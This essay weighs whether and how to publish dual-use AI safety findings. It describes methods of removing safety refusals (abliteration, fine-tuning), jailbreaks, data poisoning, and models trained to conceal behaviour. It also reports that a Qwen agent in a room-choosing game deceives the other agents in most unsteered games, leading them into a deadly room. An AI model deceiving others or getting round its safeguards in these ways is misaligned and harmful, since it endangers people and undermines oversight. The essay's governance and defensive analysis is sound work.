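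On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, the steering method raised the honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%. In a game where hidden impostors deceive the rest of a crew, steering only the impostors raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95%. When an AI investigator used the method to examine models trained to conceal a behaviour, it found the behaviour about 80% to 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for an earlier honesty-steering tool.

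The same direction also made a model with emergent misalignment more honest. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had lowered the model's MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4%. Because this is higher than the score before fine-tuning, steering probably increases honesty in general rather than reversing the specific effect of the fine-tuning. The MASK score doesn't show whether the model's other bad behaviour went away.

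Even selective steering reduced Llama's general ability, because neutral text often fell near or below the boundary and the method changed tokens that needed no correction. A gentler version preserved ability better but raised the MASK score only to 75.5%.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tried the same honesty direction in a new game. Four AI agents each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth most to an agent that gets it alone, and the fourth is deadly. Only one agent knows which room is deadly, and nobody tells it to deceive the others. Without steering, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters deceived them in 86% of games, counting silence about the danger as deception. As the steering got stronger, the rate fell to 67%, 35%, 4% and 0%. At least one other agent entered the deadly room in 92% of games without steering and in none at the highest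 strength.

Each condition had only 49 games, so a true deception rate of up to about 7% is compatible with seeing none. The two papers share authors, so the second isn't independent confirmation. The informed agent also lost its advantage when it was honest. It got a food room to itself in 80% of games without steering and 27% with the strongest steering, though Casey and colleagues couldn't rule out some loss of ability.

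### Who gains from a reversible tool?

A tool can work equally well in both directions and still be far more useful in one of them. Reversing the honesty direction might make a model lie, but this would give an attacker little. Herbster and colleagues began their main tests with system prompts that already made the models dishonest, so anyone who controls the system prompt can get lies without steering. Suppressing refusal is more useful to attackers because safety-trained models refuse harmful requests by default.

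Attackers and defenders also need different levels of reliability. A model that scores 81.2% on MASK is still dishonest in 18.8% of cases, which is a lot for a company that serves millions of people. An attack that worked 81.2% of the time would be enough for almost anyone who needed a single answer, but not for a saboteur who needs a tampered model's flaw to stay hidden.

Access matters more than either of these. Steering requires white-box access, so on hosted models it mostly favours the defender, because customers can't undo the provider's steering. Someone with their own copy of the model can remove the defensive steering and add any other steering direction instead. Businesses that build on another company's closed model can't use steering at all, a limitation that Herbster and colleagues acknowledge.

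### A defender's advantage against whom?

Two well-known forum posts about the risks of interpretability are easy to misread as being about misuse. One of them, *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (Hobbhahn, 2022), argues that interpretability usually helps alignment much more than it helps companies build more capable models. It argues that a tool that made networks easy to read would improve safety at once, because people could act on what they saw, while using the same insight to build a better model would take further work. Hobbhahn also thought that alignment more or less requires understanding a system, while developers can improve capabilities by trial and error.

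These claims are about capabilities. For misuse, the first reason supports the opposite conclusion, because the refusal direction helped attackers sooner than defenders. Hobbhahn allowed that a very good understanding of one specific phenomenon might give defenders almost no advantage. Refusal is a specific phenomenon, so this exception fits it better than the general rule does. The post also borrows a warning from biosecurity that research which creates a new danger in order to study defences is certain to produce the danger but not the defence. That warning applies more readily to misuse than to capabilities.

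Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported interpretability research but didn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. If it was going to succeed well enough to matter for safety, he expected researchers to find such insights first, so they would need to start working privately before they found them. He suggested a network of people at different organisations who would share results freely with each other and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it was much more important to keep direct capabilities research private than to keep interpretability research private.

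One commenter replied that secrecy does more harm than it seems to if progress comes from software that thousands of people use and improve, and less if it comes from a single great insight. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone inspect their models.

Soares expected the danger to come with deep understanding, but misuse can come sooner. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction without knowing what it represented, and people used it within weeks, so a policy of closing the field once it succeeds would have come too late. His network might still help by letting researchers test defences before an attack became public, but it would have excluded some of the outside groups that later built defences.

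Barez and colleagues point out that someone can use a method for correcting a model's factual errors to insert false information instead. They advise researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold the details when the harm warrants it. They also want developers to combine different safeguards and test them against attackers who know exactly how they work.

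They nevertheless oppose restricting interpretability research, because openness lets outsiders check and replicate results and find failures that would otherwise be missed. The two positions are consistent, since a researcher can publish a finding and leave out the details that make it easy to exploit. This is harder when the method is as simple as a difference of averages, because any description that lets others check the method also lets them use it.

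## How can the benefit and harm of publishing such a finding be weighed?

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics often answered with arguments from computer security, where people who find a software flaw usually publish it after giving the manufacturer time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that this practice might not suit AI. The practice works for software because a fix often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches most users through automatic updates.

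One proposed framework helps researchers judge whether a finding in another field has the same advantages. It covers only deliberate misuse, so they must still weigh the ordinary benefits of open science separately.

### What each side knows and can use

Publishing a finding adds little harm if attackers would discover it themselves or learn it from one another anyway. The harm also depends on whether they would read the paper, understand it and have everything else they need to use it. Some defensive knowledge helps attackers too, since knowing how a detector works can show them how to evade it.

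Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what a researcher releases. A scientific insight helps experts who had almost reached it. Code mainly helps less skilled people, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford the training. Abliterated models fit this last case only loosely, because the edit costs little and a finished model mainly saves its user effort.

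Defenders may also have known about the weakness already, or may be unable to use what they learn. Whether publishing helps them depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it spreads. The owner of a website can protect every visitor with one change, but locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and acknowledged that the only simple way to fully prevent this was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

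Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would worsen misuse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are on average harder to fix than software. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe still expected some solution to exist in many cases.

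That reason mostly doesn't apply to the findings discussed here, because the developer can retrain the model to fix the weakness. A hosted model is fairly similar to software in this respect. An open-weight model that people have already downloaded is more like the locks, except that the person who would have to install the fix may be the one who wants to exploit the weakness.

### The framework applied to five kinds of finding

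The entries below are judgements based on the evidence in the preceding sections.

| Finding | What attackers had anyway | How easily they can use it | What defenders gained | Whether a fix can spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Cheap fine-tuning and base models | Very easily, once others had written tools | A precise target for new kinds of safety training | Only to future models |
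| Explanations of jailbreaks | Many jailbreaks found by trial and error | With difficulty, and usually only with the weights | Detectors that read activations | Quickly, on hosted models |
| Removing safety by fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning software | Easily, given suitable examples | A reason to test models before release and screen customers' data | To fine-tuning services, but not to downloaded weights |
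| Data poisoning | The general idea, but not how few documents it might take | With difficulty, because the text has to reach the training data | A reason to inspect data that seemed safe | Before training, if the developer can recognise the poison |
| Model organisms | Fine-tuning on bad data | Moderately easily, but most attackers would need a different flaw | Known flaws for testing detectors | Only as far as detectors work |

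The refusal direction and fine-tuning results look similar in the second column, but attackers could use the refusal direction without any examples of harmful answers. The poisoning result gave attackers a more surprising fact than most of the others did. Poisoning still seems easier to defend against than abliteration, because the developer can act after the attacker does.

Shevlane and Dafoe treat potential harm as a multiplier, so the same method of removing refusals matters more as open-weight models become more capable.

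### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers would succeed 100 times a year against products built on some model if nobody published a new attack. Publishing it would add 30 successes, but would also lead to a fix. The fix stops half of all attacks wherever people install it, and 60% of the products install it. If attackers choose their targets at random,

attacks = (*B* + *E*) × (1 − *r* × *s*)

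where *B* is the number without publication, *E* the extra number, *r* the share of products with the fix and *s* the share of attacks it stops. The result is 130 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 91, so publishing prevents nine attacks a year. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this:

| Situation | Attacks if nobody publishes | Attacks after publication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication leads to the fix | 100 | 91 | −9 |
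| No fix is available | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Publication leads to the fix, but attackers already have an equal method | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| No fix is available, and attackers already have an equal method | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Defenders would have found the fix anyway | 70 | 91 | +21 |

"Attackers already have this" is therefore a strong argument for publishing only if publication also helps defenders. Without a fix, it shows at most that publishing does no harm. The last row is just as important but less often mentioned. If defenders already know what they need to know, the only effect of publication is more attacks.

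The balance also depends on how soon the fix arrives. If it takes a year, publication causes 30 extra attacks in the first year and prevents nine in each later year, so it doesn't reduce the total number of attacks until the fifth year. By then most users would probably have moved to another model.

The assumption about random targets suits jailbreaks, where the attacker has to deal with somebody else's product, but it fails for abliteration. Someone who wants a model without refusals chooses a copy without the fix, so *r* is effectively zero for them, however many others install the fix. For models that are already public, abliteration belongs in one of the two rows without a fix, depending on whether fine-tuning counts as an equal method. Fine-tuning is nearly equal for an expert, but it evidently wasn't for most hobbyists.

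### Which reasons for release can anyone check?

Researchers seldom have figures like these, and they defend publication in other ways in their ethics statements. A few papers on refusal can't represent the whole field, but their statements show how much the arguments differ.

In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) improved a standard way of erasing the refusal direction while a model runs. They argue in their impact statement that refusal removal is already public and that the new method "is not a stronger attack than existing ones". But according to the abstract, it raised attack success by 29 and 46 percentage points on two models where the standard method had worked poorly.

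Both statements could be true if some other public attack already worked just as well on those two models. The main experiments can't show this because they compare only variants of the same kind of erasure. But anyone with the models could easily test it by running the best public attack on them and comparing the results.

The claim that refusal removal is already public is even easier to check, because papers have dates. But it proves less, since a public method can still fail on a particular model. An attacker cares whether a public method has already worked on the model they want to use.

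Arditi and colleagues' claim that their method only "marginally lowers the bar" is much harder to check than the cost of the edit, because it depends on how other people behave. The researchers could measure the cost before publishing, but not how many hobbyists would use the method.

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) made no claim about how much attackers would gain. In their ethical statement, they say the work is meant to understand how safety training fails, and they strongly discourage misuse. Readers can't verify a purpose, and discouragement won't stop anyone who intends harm. A better argument, which the statement doesn't use, is that the paper also presents a defence built on the same analysis. On one benchmark, the defence reduced jailbreak success from 58% to 12% in a Llama model and from 68% to 5% in a Qwen model, results that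 other researchers can test.

Young defended the release of edited models with a narrower claim, that comparable models were already available, but added that this didn't mean they were equally effective. Young had looked for public versions of all ten models in the study with refusals removed, and found them for nine. The study also tested how well the public versions worked for five of those nine. A researcher can do little more to check such a claim before releasing anything.

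### How small steps add up

Each of these arguments compares a new paper with a baseline that earlier papers have already shifted. Arditi and colleagues noted that cheap fine-tuning could already remove refusal. Two years later, Dang and Ngo cited Arditi and colleagues as evidence that refusal removal was already public. Both were right about the literature at the time, but small increases in risk from successive papers can add up.

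Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, and each of ten papers reduces the remaining work by a fifth. After ten papers it takes

100 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 hours

Harm can rise suddenly even if the work an attack takes falls gradually. The first paper saves 20 hours and the tenth saves fewer than three, which makes the later papers look the most harmless, but one of them may bring the attack within reach of a large group of people who had only 12 hours to spare.

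The *Ethics Guidelines* of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* note that real-world impact "often emerges from the cumulative progress of many papers", which makes it hard to attribute to any one of them. Shevlane and Dafoe go further, arguing that researchers should disregard both the argument that a paper adds only a little and the argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, and decide as if they were choosing a policy for the whole field. Researchers would still consider what attackers could discover by themselves.

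This rule prevents each group from using the others as an excuse, but it can be a bad guide for a group acting alone. If everyone else publishes, a researcher who stays silent barely slows attackers and deprives defenders of whatever the paper would have taught them. The rule makes the most sense for organizations that can influence many researchers at once, such as conferences, journals and funders.

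### Between full release and silence

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide release decisions into what researchers release (content), when (timing), and to whom (distribution). They point out that few AI researchers have ever published everything. Many papers omit the code, data or trained model needed for a straightforward replication, usually for practical or commercial reasons. Withholding something because it is dangerous therefore departs less from normal practice than it may seem.

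The most common way to restrict content is to publish the method but withhold the code or weights. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, this mainly hinders less skilled attackers. Its effect is limited when the method is simple, as with the refusal direction. A researcher can also release code selectively, for example by publishing the full code for a detector but only a description of the attack it detects.

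Researchers can also publish a measurement without the method behind it. Lermen and colleagues came close to this when they reported how cheaply they could remove a model's safeguards but kept the exact details private, and US officials accepted the result. But the measurement alone is of little use to a developer who wants to build a defence.

Publishing only the final percentage can also mislead readers, because they can't detect errors in the scoring. Dang and Ngo found that one widely used automatic judge nearly always labels broken, repetitive text harmful, while another almost never does. This can create a false difference of 46 points between two attacks.

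Delaying publication is useful only if someone uses the time. While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages over several months, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to demonstrate that an attacker could do the same. They showed that two capable students could build such a model, but they also gave it to people who couldn't have built it themselves.

Telling the developer first is the most useful form of delay for a hosted model. Before publishing, Qi and colleagues told OpenAI how fine-tuning removed its models' safeguards. For an open-weight model, a long delay makes sense mainly when the next release is close.

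Researchers can also restrict distribution. In a 2023 forum post, two interpretability researchers proposed sharing the riskiest work only with a few trusted people and publishing low-risk work widely. They described options that reach progressively wider audiences, from a private document to a specialist forum, a preprint and a major conference. They considered detection methods such as probes less risky than basic insights into how networks work. They also warned that a few decisions probably account for most of the harm and benefit, so five publications without bad consequences are weak evidence that the sixth will be safe.

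Their main concern was that interpretability might speed up AI capabilities, and audience size is a reasonable guide to that risk. It is a poor guide to misuse, because one reader who turns a finding into easy-to-use software can matter more than thousands who only read about it. The refusal direction, for example, first appeared on a specialist forum, which has one of the narrower audiences in their scheme, and still spread widely.

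The post also gives a reason to keep some work private that doesn't involve attackers. If researchers publish every test for deception, developers may train their models to pass those tests without making the models honest. Some of Che and colleagues' team guarded against a similar problem by keeping an attack secret from their co-authors.

### What Young's gate did

Young's comparison of older and newer models produced 46 edited models. Young published 36 openly, put five behind a gate on Hugging Face and withheld five.

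The five gated models were versions of OLMo 2 32B, the only model in the study for which Young found no public version without refusals, so they added the most to what was already available. Anyone who wants them needs a Hugging Face account and has to share their contact details with Young. Approval is automatic, so the gate records access but doesn't limit who can get the weights, as Young acknowledges. It may still discourage someone who is afraid of leaving a trace.

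Young withheld the five edited versions of Gemma 2 27B because sharing them might have broken Google's terms for Gemma, which forbid attempts to get around its safety filters. Withholding them kept little from attackers, since other people had already published similar versions of the same model. If marginal uplift had been the only consideration, Young would have released Gemma and withheld OLMo 2. Releasing OLMo 2, if it was a mistake, probably did little damage, since people could already download a newer OLMo model without refusals.

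A stricter gate would have a person check each applicant. That could keep out most casual users, but it protects the weights only until somebody with access shares them. Suppose each approved person has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 people and 63% for 100. Gates therefore suit small groups and short periods. For several months, the makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news so that researchers can study it, gave the larger version only to researchers who emailed them. They then released it to everyone.

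Researchers who compare defences or detectors need identical models, and code alone may not give them that, because running the same procedure again doesn't always produce the same model. When Young rebuilt four of the edited models on a different graphics processor, the number of refusals per 100 test requests changed by five to nine. This was a good reason to share the edited models with at least some people, though vetted access would also have served this purpose.

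Young also published the automatic judge's verdict on every answer and kept the harmful answers private. Other researchers can check the statistics without receiving dangerous text, but they would have to generate the answers again to check the judge's verdicts.

### What secrecy costs

Defenders need to know how reliable an attack is, which requires someone else to repeat the experiment. The makers of one method for removing refusals reported that their edited version of Qwen3.8 27B refused none of 100 test requests. Using the same method, Young got 59 refusals in one run and 63 in another, so a developer who saw only the makers' figure would overestimate how dependable the method is. But another public version of the same model almost never refused in Young's tests, so a developer who saw only Young's attempts with the method would underestimate what an attacker can download.

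Secrecy also affects who gets to do research. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restricting publication could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy companies and countries. A company might also claim that a result is dangerous to keep a commercial advantage. They suggest that established procedures run by trusted institutions would make such claims harder to abuse. Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication lets outsiders see what companies are working on, which they need to hold those companies to account.

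These drawbacks are greatest when researchers withhold the finding itself. Researchers who publish the finding and method but withhold the finished weights lose much less, because outsiders can still repeat the work and dispute the conclusion.

### What conferences and journals require

Conferences and journals could apply a common policy, but their current rules mostly leave the decision to authors. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), from one of the largest AI conferences, comes closest to addressing these cases. It says that authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct, and that authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. It also says that authors should provide enough information for others to reproduce their results.

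These demands conflict when a description of the method is all an attacker needs. They are easier to reconcile for complicated methods, because NeurIPS accepts different kinds of information and authors can describe their code without releasing it. The disclosure rule is meant for systems whose owner can repair them, so it does little for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Other venues differ in how much they demand. TMLR expects a paper with a new attack to include defences or other ways to reduce the harm, and can reject papers in rare cases. ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify direct risks and explain their decisions. It strongly encourages them to propose remedies, but they needn't deal fully with speculative misuse of general methods. For 2027, ICLR makes the ethics statement optional and lists "potentially harmful insights"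 among the subjects it can cover.

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) observed that computer security conferences increasingly required ethical analysis, citing the USENIX Security Symposium as an example. For 2026, USENIX required every submission to include an ethics appendix. Its preliminary call for 2027 only strongly encourages one, but requires every paper to explain how readers can get its code and data or why they can't.

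Authors may keep material private because of "adversarial risk", but they should still show it to reviewers in confidence where possible. This is a useful compromise for dual-use findings because independent reviewers can check the work before anyone decides what the public should see. Authors can also ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the conference opens in August, which delays the earliest papers by about seven months.

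A delay like this achieves little if the work is already online, and USENIX lets authors post their papers publicly during review. Arditi and colleagues had already made their method public in a forum post before a conference could have reviewed the ethics of their paper. A review could influence a release like that only if it took place before the first post, and at present that is usually up to the researchers, their supervisors and their employers.
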